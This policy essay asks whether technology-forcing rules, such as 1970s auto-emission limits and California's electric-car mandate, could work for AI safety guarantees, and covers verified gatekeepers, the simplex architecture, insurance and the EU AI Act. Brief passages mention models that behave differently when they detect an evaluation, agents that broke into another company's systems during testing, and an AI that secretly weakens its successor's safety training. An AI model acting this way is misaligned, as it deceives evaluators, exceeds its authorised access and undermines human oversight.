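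On December 31, 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act. From the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides would follow a year later. Each car had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles. A company could be fined up to $10,000 for every car that did not comply, or up to $10 billion for a million cars. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, said the law could do "irreparable damage to the American economy".

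The waiver allowed a single year's delay. According to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court's ruling on the law, the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant it only if all of these conditions held:

- The delay was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
- The company had made every good-faith effort to comply.
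- The company had established that effective technology was not available in time.
- Neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information showed that the technology was available.

Five companies applied for a delay in the spring of 1972. The EPA had 60 days to decide, and it used subpoenas to get test results from other carmakers and from catalyst manufacturers. Of 500 test cars, only one had met the 1975 limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles. The Academy concluded that the technology was not yet available, but thought the larger companies might meet the limits if they could replace the catalyst during the car's life and use low-lead fuel. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, adjusted the test results for wear, fuel and other factors, predicted that the companies could probably comply, and refused the delay.

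The carmakers sued, and in February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA. The judges found that the companies had shown the technology was not available and that the agency had not rebutted them, according to ELR's digest of the ruling, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973).

Ruckelshaus then gave the industry its extra year but set strict interim limits for 1975. *Time* reported that he expected the limits to put catalysts on every new car in California but on only about 10% of those sold elsewhere. But almost all carmakers adopted catalysts that year, according to Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004) in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*.

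The companies won more time in 1974 and 1975. In 1977 Congress moved the deadlines again and loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides. By 1981 most carmakers had switched to the three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants at once.

| Pollutant | Federal limit in 1970, grams per mile | Original target | Interim limit in 1975 | When the original target took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 4.1 | 0.41 by 1975 | 1.5 | 1980, five years late |
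| Carbon monoxide | 34 | 3.4 by 1975 | 15 | 1981, six years late |
| Nitrogen oxides | None | 0.4 by 1976 | 3.1 | 1994, eighteen years late |

Even these dates are slightly early, because the EPA let about a third of 1981 and 1982 cars emit up to 7 grams of carbon monoxide. The law still worked, and Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, judges that carmakers would probably not have started dealing with emissions without regulation. She also describes how lead in petrol ruined the catalysts. No carmaker could have solved this alone, so the government had to negotiate the lead's removal with the oil companies as well.

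The court noticed that a late waiver can put the company that complied at a disadvantage, which matters for any rule of this kind. In 1973, Ford was ahead of General Motors in meeting the emissions limits, but the cleaner cars drove worse. If the EPA held firm until production began and then relaxed the limits because General Motors could not meet them, Ford would be selling worse cars than its rival. A company that expects a late waiver therefore has a reason to delay its own work on meeting the standard.

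### California's zero-emission mandate

California's air was still poor after two decades of cleaner exhausts. In January 1990 General Motors showed a battery-powered concept car, the Impact, and regulators took it as evidence that such cars were feasible. That September the California Air Resources Board (CARB) required that 2% of the vehicles larger carmakers sold in the state produce no emissions by 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. CARB did not specify a technology, but Eisler (2021), in *Public Policy, Industrial Innovation, and the Zero-Emission Vehicle*, explains that only battery cars were practical at the time.

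The batteries were not good enough. Opponents told CARB that General Motors' first electric model would go only 60 to 70 miles on a charge and need new batteries every two or three years, at a cost of about $2,000. A panel of experts expected better batteries to reach the market in 2000 or 2001. But the 5% rule would require about 50,000 cars in 2001, and the maker of one promising type expected to produce only 20,000 battery packs that year.

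In March 1996 CARB removed the requirement for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10% requirement for 2003. CARB's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* shows that it worried more about how buyers would react than about whether carmakers could build the cars. The seven largest carmakers had said privately that they could build over 14,000 electric cars a year from 1998, about 70% of what the 2% rule implied. But CARB feared that many cars with poor batteries would put drivers off electric cars for much longer than five years. In return for the delay, the carmakers promised to sell cleaner petrol cars across the country and to test advanced batteries with real customers.

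In 1998 CARB began giving partial credit for very clean cars that were not electric. In 2001 it cut the share of cars that had to be emission-free to 2%. CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026) puts that share at between 4,450 and 15,450 vehicles from 2003. The original rule would have required about 100,000 a year. A federal judge blocked the new version in 2002. In 2003 CARB postponed the start to 2005 and let large carmakers meet the emission-free requirement by building a few hundred fuel-cell cars between them. CARB's *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004) counts just over 4,000 battery cars placed in California between 1998 and 2003.

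CARB called the programme a huge success anyway, because it had encouraged hybrids and very clean petrol cars. But the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC, 2007) found that the mandate had done little to make battery cars cheaper or better, and that the repeated changes may have slowed innovation by leaving companies unsure what they would have to sell. Dixon, Porche and Kulick (2002), in *Driving Emissions to Zero*, had advised the state to drop the zero-emission requirement and tighten its ordinary emission limits instead.

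Good batteries came later, from lithium-ion technology that electronics companies first developed for portable devices. The US Department of Energy estimates that the cost of battery packs for cars and other light vehicles fell by about 90% between 2008 and 2023, according to Davis Vanguard's *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On* (2026). In 2022 CARB felt able to require that all new cars sold in the state be zero-emission or plug-in hybrids by 2035, though Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission for that rule in 2025.

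### Why the results differed

With the converter added, a car still did the same job. Chen and colleagues estimate that emission controls cost $875 to $1,350 per car in 1981, in 2002 prices, and that the rules hardly affected total sales. A battery car with a 70-mile range was a different product, and a worse one for most drivers.

Partial success was also worth more under the Clean Air Act than under CARB's zero-emission requirement. When carmakers could not cut pollution by 90%, the EPA could halve the previous limit instead and still get cleaner air. A car that emits half as much is not a zero-emission car, so CARB could only require fewer zero-emission cars or change what counted as one, and it did both.

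Independent suppliers also helped the EPA. Catalyst makers wanted to sell catalysts, so they had no reason to pretend the target was out of reach. Lee, Veloso and colleagues found in *Forcing technological change* (2010) that suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s, before carmakers took the lead. The equipment they pioneered is now the basis of an industry with $26 billion in annual American sales, according to the EPA. With batteries, the buyer controlled the supplier. General Motors owned 60% of its joint venture with Ovonic, the company behind the best rechargeable battery of the day, and decided what the venture would manufacture. Eisler argues, based on the private papers of two people involved, that General Motors used its electric car partly to show regulators that the mandate was unworkable.

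Carmakers found it harder to get delays from the EPA than from CARB. After the one-year waiver, the EPA's deadlines mostly depended on Congress, while CARB could rewrite its own rule and did so four times in seven years. Airbags are a useful comparison because the same carmakers faced a deadline for them in 1973. Lee and colleagues describe earlier research that attributes that rule's failure partly to the safety agency's power to postpone it. General Motors sold only 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, and airbags did not return in large numbers until the late 1980s. Lee and colleagues think the technology was also partly to blame, since airbags are more complicated than people making this comparison assume.

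### The same conditions for AI guarantees

A proof about software is an even better regulatory target than a car's emissions in grams per mile. A laboratory has to run the car and measure its exhaust, while a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid in a few minutes or hours. A law could ban AI agents from deleting or sending files outside a permitted set, starting in 2029, and require developers to prove that their agents comply. No comparable test measures how likely a chatbot is to help with a mass-casualty attack.

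A score on a safety test would be a risky substitute for lawmakers to use, as cars also show. In 2015 CARB discovered that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that switched on the full emission controls only under test conditions. AI models that recognise an evaluation can mislead testers in a similar way, even though nobody designed them to.

Software also has a known line of research, and AI systems are making proofs much easier to produce. For open conversation, the comparison with batteries is too optimistic. In 1990 California's regulators had seen a working electric car, and engineers knew they needed a lighter, cheaper and longer-lasting battery. Nobody has built even a poor version of a general chatbot with a guarantee against serious misuse, and researchers do not agree on what the missing part would look like.

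Rapid progress makes forecasting harder still. The 1975 cars were much like the 1971 cars, so the EPA knew what it was regulating. If the effective compute of frontier systems grows tenfold a year, a standard with a four-year deadline will apply to systems with 10,000 times the effective compute of today's. A specification that is achievable for today's agents could be useless by then, though better AI systems might also have made a stricter one possible.

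Verification companies such as Theorem would profit from a guarantee requirement, and insurers and auditors might support it too. But the frontier developers own the models that write the best proofs. They could earn money from verified software while telling the regulator that nothing similar is possible for their chatbots, and few outsiders could contradict them. Their position resembles General Motors' with Ovonic more than the catalyst makers'. Public funding such as ARIA's for independent verification tools could help a regulator check the developers' claims.

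The EPA had to build its own knowledge in the same way. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, the settlement of the conspiracy case stopped carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, so nobody knew about all of it. The agency gathered the missing information through technical assessments and public hearings between 1972 and 1975. An AI regulator would need similar powers to demand test results from developers and their suppliers.

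The standard would also need to resist delay. The American arrangements of 2026 are a poor start because they depend on officials' discretion rather than published standards. Congress could write a deadline into law, as it did in 1970, so that only another vote could move it, but a mistaken target would then take longer to correct.

The penalty is more believable for AI developers than it was for carmakers. The court observed in 1973 that the EPA could in theory shut down the car industry but undoubtedly never would, because about one American job in seven depended on it. An AI developer that missed a deadline for new models could keep selling its old ones, so a regulator could enforce the rule without closing the company. Competition from abroad would still create pressure for a waiver. The regulator could charge developers a fee for every month they used the waiver, to avoid punishing the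 one that had complied.

A technology-forcing rule therefore looks reasonable where a gatekeeper can make an existing product safer without changing what it is for, as the converter did. The rule could start with a loose bound or a short list of forbidden actions and become stricter every year. If a rule demanded a full guarantee for general chatbots by a fixed date, regulators would probably postpone it, give credit for something easier, or both, as happened with California's mandate.

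### Bans that lift when safety is shown

Some people want a stronger rule with no deadline, which would ban further development until someone has shown that it is safe. This rule would not require a forecast of when the technology will arrive, because the ban would last until then.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a standard before anyone can meet it. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work would be done safely and controllably. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers.

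Consensus is a different test from a guarantee. Scientists might agree without a proof that a system is safe, or reject a proof because they doubt the world model it relies on. The statement does not specify who would decide whether a consensus exists, but a law would have to.

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a conditional pause on other advanced AI. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no condition for lifting the ban. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models, without developers having to prove anything first. The agency would also oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence already built. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in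 prison, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

The bill defines superintelligence broadly enough to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Depending on how a court interpreted "broad range", that could cover models that companies already sell. The bill also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to the danger its supporters describe.

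Opponents of conditional bans can object that a test nobody can pass amounts to a ban. On this view, legislators who want a ban should vote for one openly rather than present it as a safety standard that a company could meet by working hard. An impossible test also loses the main benefit of technology forcing. Carmakers invested in catalysts because they expected to sell cars with them, but a company that sees no way to pass will spend its money on lobbying or moving abroad.

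Supporters can reply that if the danger is as great as they say, this result is intended, because they want to stop systems that nobody can show to be safe. American law already accepts the principle on a smaller scale. In *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the Supreme Court let states enforce pollution limits that a power company said it had no feasible way to meet. Johnson notes that a state could therefore shut down a plant for missing a limit that no commercial technology could yet meet.

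The reply depends heavily on the size of the danger. Suppose superintelligence would bring benefits worth $5 trillion a year but had a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people. If we value each life at only $1 million, the expected loss is $400 trillion, so it would be worth waiting up to 80 years for a version that was certainly safe. If the chance were one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $80 billion, and waiting more than about six days would cost more than it saved. Counting future generations would make the loss larger, and the calculation assumes that nobody else builds the system in the meantime.

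A long wait for a system that passes a safety test can be worthwhile if a safe system eventually results, but a test that can never be met becomes a permanent ban and gives up the benefits for good. Legislators could reduce this problem by stating what evidence would end the ban, funding research into producing it, and asking an independent body to report regularly on whether the test is still the right one. The objection to a test that nobody can pass is much stronger for ordinary chatbots, because their dangers would rarely justify giving up the product.

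### Paying for the gap

Governments could also reward guarantees before requiring them. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes incentives for AI safety, partly because he sees little political support for mandates in the United States. He also argues that nobody yet knows enough to write good mandates, and that paying for safety work now would make later mandates more effective.

One of Arbel's proposals is a tax credit for safety research. He compares it with a 1983 American law that gave drug companies credits for developing treatments for rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed where they spent some of it. He thinks AI companies need a similar incentive, since OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave the team 1% to 2%.

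For guarantees, a research credit would mainly reduce the initial cost of writing specifications and building verifiers. In the earlier example, a 25% credit on the company's $200 million initial cost would let it break even after 15 models instead of 20.

Companies may relabel ordinary research as safety work to claim the credit. Arbel acknowledges that many safety benchmarks improve just because models become more capable, and he would rely on audits to identify real safety work. Requiring a guarantee is a simpler check. The government could withhold part of the credit until the company publishes a specification and a proof that anyone can verify, though officials would still have to reject trivial specifications.

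Arbel would also give a credit, possibly 10%, to customers who use certified systems. Suppose a business spends $100,000 a year on an AI service and could switch to a certified one at the same price. The credit would be worth $10,000, so the business will switch if the certified system's weaker performance costs it less than that. This could easily be enough for verified software, which often works as well as the unverified kind, but it would not persuade many people to replace a general chatbot with a much narrower product. Customers of certified foreign developers could also get the credit, so those developers would have a reason to seek certificates without any international agreement.

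Government purchasing could go further, because a government can promise to buy something that does not exist yet, as the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines did with federal money. Arbel suggests giving priority in federal contracts and faster security clearances to companies that lead on safety. An agency could reward a guarantee by committing to buy a fixed amount of software from the first developers to prove that it meets a published specification. Officials would have to want this, and the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 suggests that some government buyers would rather have fewer restrictions.

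### Liability and insurance

A government can also offer protection from lawsuits, which costs it little. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers that choose to join. A developer that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost and method, with safeguards to stop them from competing on leniency.

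Ball does not ask for guarantees, and he doubts that anyone will ever understand and control AI systems perfectly. Under his plan, a developer would get the same protection for good testing as for a proof, so it would normally choose testing. A legislature that wanted to reward proofs could give broader protection to developers that supplied them.

Any extra protection from liability would have to be chosen carefully. If a company has a sound proof that its system cannot send customer records to outsiders, it will face no valid claims over such leaks. Protection against those claims would be valuable only if the proof's assumptions were wrong, and then the victims would be left with the losses. It would be better to keep the company liable for the harm it says it has ruled out and protect it from some other claims, such as those over customers who use its system for ordinary fraud. However,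 the company would then have less reason to prevent that fraud.

Insurance can reward a guarantee without removing anyone's right to sue. Suppose the law requires a developer to carry $10 billion of cover against a catastrophe. If the insurer thinks a claim has a 1% chance each year, the expected annual payout is $100 million, and the premium will be somewhat higher. If the developer can show that the chance is below one in a million, the expected payout falls below $10,000. The insurer would lose heavily if the guarantee were wrong, so it would have a strong reason to examine the world model before lowering the premium.

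Insurance can lead companies to take more risks, since someone else will pay for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that it reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring outweighs this effect. He thinks it has the most potential for catastrophic accidents, because a company has too little reason to prevent losses larger than it could pay. He expects the market to leave these risks uninsured by default, and suggests a narrow legal requirement that would encourage a specialised insurer, perhaps one that the developers own jointly. Under his proposal, a developer could not insure itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research.

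The discount would be too small to pay for a long capability lag. Saving $100 million a year would matter to a company choosing between two gatekeepers, but not to one that would lose billions in sales by replacing its chatbot. An insurer also pays no more than the policy limit. If a disaster could cost $1 trillion, a premium for $10 billion of cover reflects only 1% of the possible damage, and no premium can reflect a disaster that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

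## Confining guarantees to high-stakes uses

A government that cannot get a safety guarantee for general chatbots could still require one where an AI system's mistake would do serious physical harm. Frontier developers could keep training and selling general models without one, but anyone who used AI to run a power grid, screen DNA orders or drive a car would need a guarantee for that system.

This compromise avoids much of the capability lag, because a gatekeeper's guarantee holds even when the underlying model is unverified. A grid operator could use the best model available and would lose performance only because of the gatekeeper's conservative limits.

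### A capable controller and a simple backup

A gatekeeper is enough for a DNA synthesis machine, which does no harm while idle, but a moving car also needs a backup, because it would run off the road if the gatekeeper blocked every steering command.

Engineers handle such cases with the simplex architecture, which combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple backup controller, and a verifier that selects which one to use. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers safely on dangerous equipment.

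The verifier must check whether the backup could still keep the system safe, not just whether the system will be safe a moment from now. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. Engineers therefore work with recoverable states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as a set of safe states that the system never leaves once the backup is in control. The capable controller can do anything that keeps the system in a recoverable state.

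1. The capable controller proposes an action.
2. The verifier uses the world model to work out every state that the action could lead to.
3. The verifier checks that the backup could keep the system safe from each of those states.
4. If the check succeeds, the action goes ahead. If it fails, the backup takes over.
5. At the next step the capable controller proposes again, and it regains control as soon as a proposal passes.

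*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says such a design aims to limit a learned controller's authority without trying to verify the whole controller. The backup can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

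### What the safety margin costs

Suppose a large battery stores electricity for a town, and its cells must never get hotter than 60 °C. An AI controller decides every minute how much power to draw. At full power, the cells warm by at most 3 degrees in a minute. After the backup disconnects the battery, heat from inside the cells can raise their temperature by up to 2 more degrees in the first minute, and then they cool.

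The verifier checks one minute of the proposed action followed by one minute of the backup. If the temperature is now T, it could reach T + 3 after the first minute and T + 5 after the second. The verifier therefore allows full power only if T + 5 ≤ 60, that is, if T is 55 or below.

Suppose the cells are at 55 degrees and the controller proposes full power. The verifier allows it, and a minute later the cells are at 58. If the controller proposes full power again, the temperature could reach 63 within two minutes, so the backup disconnects the battery. The cells rise to 60 at most and then cool. Checking two steps ahead is enough here because the temperature can only fall after the second step. The verifier doesn't need to predict what the AI controller will propose later.

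Without the verifier, a perfect controller could hold the cells just below 60 °C. If the verifier treats every proposal as full power, the controller can hold them at 55 °C at most. The cells produce heat roughly in proportion to the square of the power, and lose it in proportion to how much warmer they are than the air. In air at 20 °C, the cells can be 35 degrees warmer than the air instead of 40, so the battery can sustain √(35/40), or about 94%, of the power it could sustain without the verifier.

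| Conditions | Safety margin | Hottest steady temperature | Sustained power lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check every minute, air at 20 °C | 3 + 2 = 5 degrees | 55 °C | 6% |
| A check every ten seconds, air at 20 °C | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 degrees | 57.5 °C | 3% |
| A check every minute, air at 40 °C | 3 + 2 = 5 degrees | 55 °C | 13% |
| A check every minute, air at 20 °C, poorly measured battery | 9 + 6 = 15 degrees | 45 °C | 21% |

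In the last row, engineers who have not measured the battery well assume that it heats three times as fast as it does. The loss comes from slow checks and poor knowledge of the battery, so it would be the same even if the controller were a program that everyone understood.

Engineers can recover some of the loss. A verifier that checked each proposal could allow gentle use, adding at most 1 degree a minute, up to 57 degrees. With a better backup, such as a cooling pump that cut the extra heating after a shutdown from 2 degrees to 1, the verifier could allow full power up to 56 degrees. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) applies a similar idea to mobile robots. The system chooses among several prepared backup controllers as conditions change, which allows the capable controller to act in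 more situations.

### Backups that nobody has verified

It can be very difficult to prove in advance that a complicated machine's backup controller works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do without that proof. The backup controller, which can itself be a neural network, writes a complete plan at each step. The plan starts with the capable controller's proposed action and ends with the system in a state where it can safely stay.

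The verifier checks each plan and stores it if it is safe. If the next plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the rest of the stored plan. The system therefore always has a checked plan to fall back on, so it stays safe whatever either controller does, provided the world model is right.

Mehmood and colleagues tried the method on simulated F-16 fighters that flew towards one another, with collision-avoidance neural networks as the backup. When three aircraft relied on the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other, under the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. With a verifier set to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, they came no closer than 1,602 feet.

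The verifier can also make a system less cautious. When four aircraft relied on the networks alone, they swerved so widely that they never came within 5,342 feet of each other. With the verifier, they stayed much closer to their intended routes and passed 1,600 feet apart. The networks alone had to keep a wide margin because nothing else prevented a collision, but with the verifier an aircraft could continue until the last moment at which a safe plan still existed.

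Checking has to keep up with the machine. For seven simulated robots, a check took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, the laptop would take 16 seconds to simulate the next minute of flight for fifteen aircraft one after another, but the system chose a new course every two seconds. A real system of that size would need faster code or more processors.

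The method also needs a safe state that the system can stay in. A car can pull over, and a drone can land. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in non-intersecting circles until a person steps in. A power grid has no equivalent, because cutting power to a city is itself a disaster. The backup would have to be a conventional control scheme that keeps the power on, and the verifier would have to check it against a model of the whole grid.

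For cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose two levels of specification. In the conditions the world model describes, the car would follow a full "rulebook" of rules ranked by importance. Outside those conditions, the backup would follow a smaller set of core rules that depends on weaker assumptions about the road. For example, the full rulebook might require the car to stay in its lane and avoid sharp braking, while the core rules might only require it to stop without hitting anyone.

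A regulator could not write one specification for all of these machines, because each needs its own rule for when the backup takes over. Somebody has to design and check each rule.

### Where a law could draw the line

A law that requires guarantees only for high-stakes uses has to define those uses. It could define them by sector, by how much harm a system could do, or by the capability of the model inside the system. Four examples show that the choice matters a great deal.

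| System | By sector, if the list includes energy, transport and biotechnology | By possible harm | By the model's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small program that opens the gates of a dam | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A frontier chatbot that answers questions about electricity bills | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A simple program that screens DNA orders | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
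| A frontier chatbot that anyone can use | Not covered | Covered, if misuse counts | Covered |

Possible harm is the most sensible test for deciding which uses need a guarantee, though someone has to estimate the harm, and a company has a reason to describe its own product as harmless. The law would also have to exclude harm that people do with a chatbot's advice, or public chatbots would need a guarantee too. Capability is the wrong test because it would cover general models, for which nobody can supply a guarantee, and leave out a system that controls a dam. A list of sectors would be easy to apply, but it would require a guarantee for a chatbot that explains electricity bills.

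Lawmakers could avoid most of these judgements by applying the requirement to equipment. Anyone who operates a DNA synthesis machine, a dam gate or a large circuit breaker would need a verified gatekeeper to check every command sent to it, including those from human intruders. Officials would then have to list dangerous machines instead of AI products, which change much faster.

### The European high-risk list

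The EU's AI Act combines several of these tests. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as robot-assisted surgery, safety components in transport, scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan.

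High-risk systems need risk management, records and human oversight, among other things, but their developers don't have to prove anything mathematically. A guarantee requirement could not simply reuse the list of high-risk uses. The list includes software that sorts job applications, where a proof would be impossible because nobody can write a full specification of a fair hiring decision, but it omits DNA synthesis, where a proof is possible.

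The AI Act's part on infrastructure is more useful, covering safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Based on draft guidelines, the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* lists an AI system that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic as an example of a high-risk system. It excludes a system that forecasts demand to help run an electricity grid, because other equipment handles the core safety functions.

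That reasoning closely resembles the simplex architecture. The AI controller in the battery example would also be a mere optimiser, because the verifier and the backup keep the cells below 60 degrees. European law leaves the optimiser alone in such a case but does not require a proof that the separate safety equipment works. A guarantee requirement could add that proof while still allowing the optimiser to be opaque.

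However, the European line leaves out some indirect harm. Another of the Service Desk's examples is an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances for planners and electricity traders. The Service Desk accepts that a bad forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but it does not treat the system as high-risk, because the link to the harm is indirect. A verified gatekeeper on each circuit breaker might not help much either, because if a thousand companies acted on the same wrong forecast, each action could be acceptable on its own.

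The timetable shows how long even a modest regime can take. The rules for the listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

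In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the delay only gives the EU more time, and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. For a guarantee requirement, the missing standards are the more serious warning. A guarantee for a grid needs an agreed mathematical model of the grid and exact limits on what may happen in it, whereas a quality management standard describes how a company should organise its work.

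A guarantee law might copy or avoid two other features of the new regulation. The regulation moves AI in machinery out of the Act's main rules and into machinery law, where officials who know the equipment handle the details. It also lets companies keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new duties if they sold at least one unit before the deadline and don't significantly change the design. This spares companies from rebuilding old products, but gives them a reason to rush a system onto the market and then leave it unchanged. A guarantee law with the same exemption could keep unverified controllers in power stations for decades.

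### How rules for specialists can backfire

Rules for particular uses can also change how carefully developers build the underlying general model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using a mathematical model of two firms. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for one use, such as health care.

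1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms.
2. The generalist decides how much performance and safety to build into its model.
3. The specialist can add to both, but cannot reduce either.
4. The finished product earns more the better and safer it is, and the firms share the revenue.

In the basic example, the two firms split the revenue equally. Each unit of safety earns one unit of revenue, and adding x units costs a firm x². The firm's share of the added revenue is x/2, so it maximizes its profit by adding 0.25 units. Both firms do this, giving the product a total safety of 0.5.

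Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to have a safety of at least 0.4. The product's safety is already 0.5, but the requirement lowers it to 0.4. If the generalist adds no safety, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.4. The generalist then gets 0.2 in revenue and spends nothing on safety, which is better than the 0.1875 it made before, so it stops investing in safety. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect.

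| Rule | Safety added by the generalist | Safety of the product | Generalist's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| At least 0.4 from the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| At least 0.3 from the generalist and 0.6 from the specialist | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| At least 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

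Stronger rules for both the generalist and the specialist make the product safer and both firms richer. Each firm gets only half of the revenue from the safety it adds, so without a law it adds less than would be best for the pair. They could promise each other to do more, but unless a law enforced those promises, the specialist, which moves last, would gain by breaking its own. The generalist can foresee this, so it would not keep its promise either.

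Laufer and colleagues proved that at least one weak rule backfires whenever costs have this quadratic form and both firms would invest in performance and safety anyway. In their simulations, the effect persisted when the firms could bargain over how to split the revenue. But safety in the model is a single quantity that either firm can supply, and the model leaves out competition between specialists.

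A guarantee for a power grid is a strong rule, so in Laufer and colleagues' model the grid would become safer. The danger is to other users of the same general-purpose AI. The paper does not work out this case, but its formulas can be applied to it. Suppose the generalist sells one AI to a grid operator and a chatbot company. Without any rules, each unit of safety it adds earns it half a unit from each customer, so it adds 0.5. Each customer then adds 0.25, so both products have a safety of 0.75.

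If the law then requires a safety level of 1 from the grid operator, the generalist earns nothing extra from the grid by making its model safer, because the grid operator will make up any shortfall. The generalist therefore cuts its own contribution to 0.25, and the chatbot's safety falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

The effect would be small if high-stakes uses brought in little of a developer's income. If they accounted for 5% of what the developer earned from safety, it would cut its contribution by 5%. Keeping some duties on the developer would still be wise. In the example, a minimum of 0.5 for the generalist would bring the chatbot back to 0.75. In practice, a legislature could require guarantees for dangerous equipment and keep testing and reporting duties for general models.

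### Dangers outside the listed uses

Some of the worst dangers of frontier AI arise outside openly high-stakes uses, such as running a power grid or driving a car. Someone who steals a model can run it without anyone controlling how it is used. A member of the public can ask an ordinary chatbot for help with an attack. A model can also do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into another company's systems.

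Ammann replies that narrow guarantees can protect the things that a rogue person or AI system would attack. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists verified hardware, software without exploitable bugs, power grids, water supplies, transport, and DNA screening combined with a stock of antibodies. She expects many such guarantees together to give broad protection. She also thinks proofs favour the defender, because an attacker can use a bug-finding AI system as well as the software's owner can, but gains nothing from searching a program that has no exploitable bugs.

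Protecting only some systems limits the damage an attacker can do more than it reduces the chance of an attack. Suppose a country secures 900 of its 1,000 water plants. If accidents strike plants at random, this prevents nine-tenths of the accidents. An attacker who wants to poison any one town can still choose one of the 100 unsecured plants, but one who wants to shut down the whole country's water can reach only a tenth of it.

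The reply is strongest for hacking, and AI-written proofs about software libraries suggest that verifying software is becoming practical. One commenter on Ammann's essay thought that better software security would be welcome but was not really an AI safety agenda. Another answered that the leading labs were nowhere near able to stop a determined state from stealing their models. Verified software could also make it harder to steal a model over the internet, though it would not stop an employee from copying it.

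A gatekeeper on a synthesis machine works equally well against a thief, a chatbot user or a rogue AI system trying to make a biological weapon. But nearly every machine needs one, because a single unprotected supplier abroad could make a sequence that all the others had refused. Guarding equipment is a much weaker defence against manipulation and fraud, which target a person's judgement. It also offers little protection if a model used inside a company secretly weakens the safety training of its successor, since no outside infrastructure is involved.

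Ammann intends her approach to contain AI systems that are very dangerous but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles. A more capable system might find a way to attack a machine through a mechanism that the engineers' world model does not include.

A more immediate problem is that pumps and circuit breakers can stay in service for decades, while frontier developers release new models every few months. The cost would also fall on water companies, grid operators and DNA suppliers, even though the developers' models make the extra protection urgent. A government could charge frontier developers a levy and spend it on securing the most dangerous equipment first.
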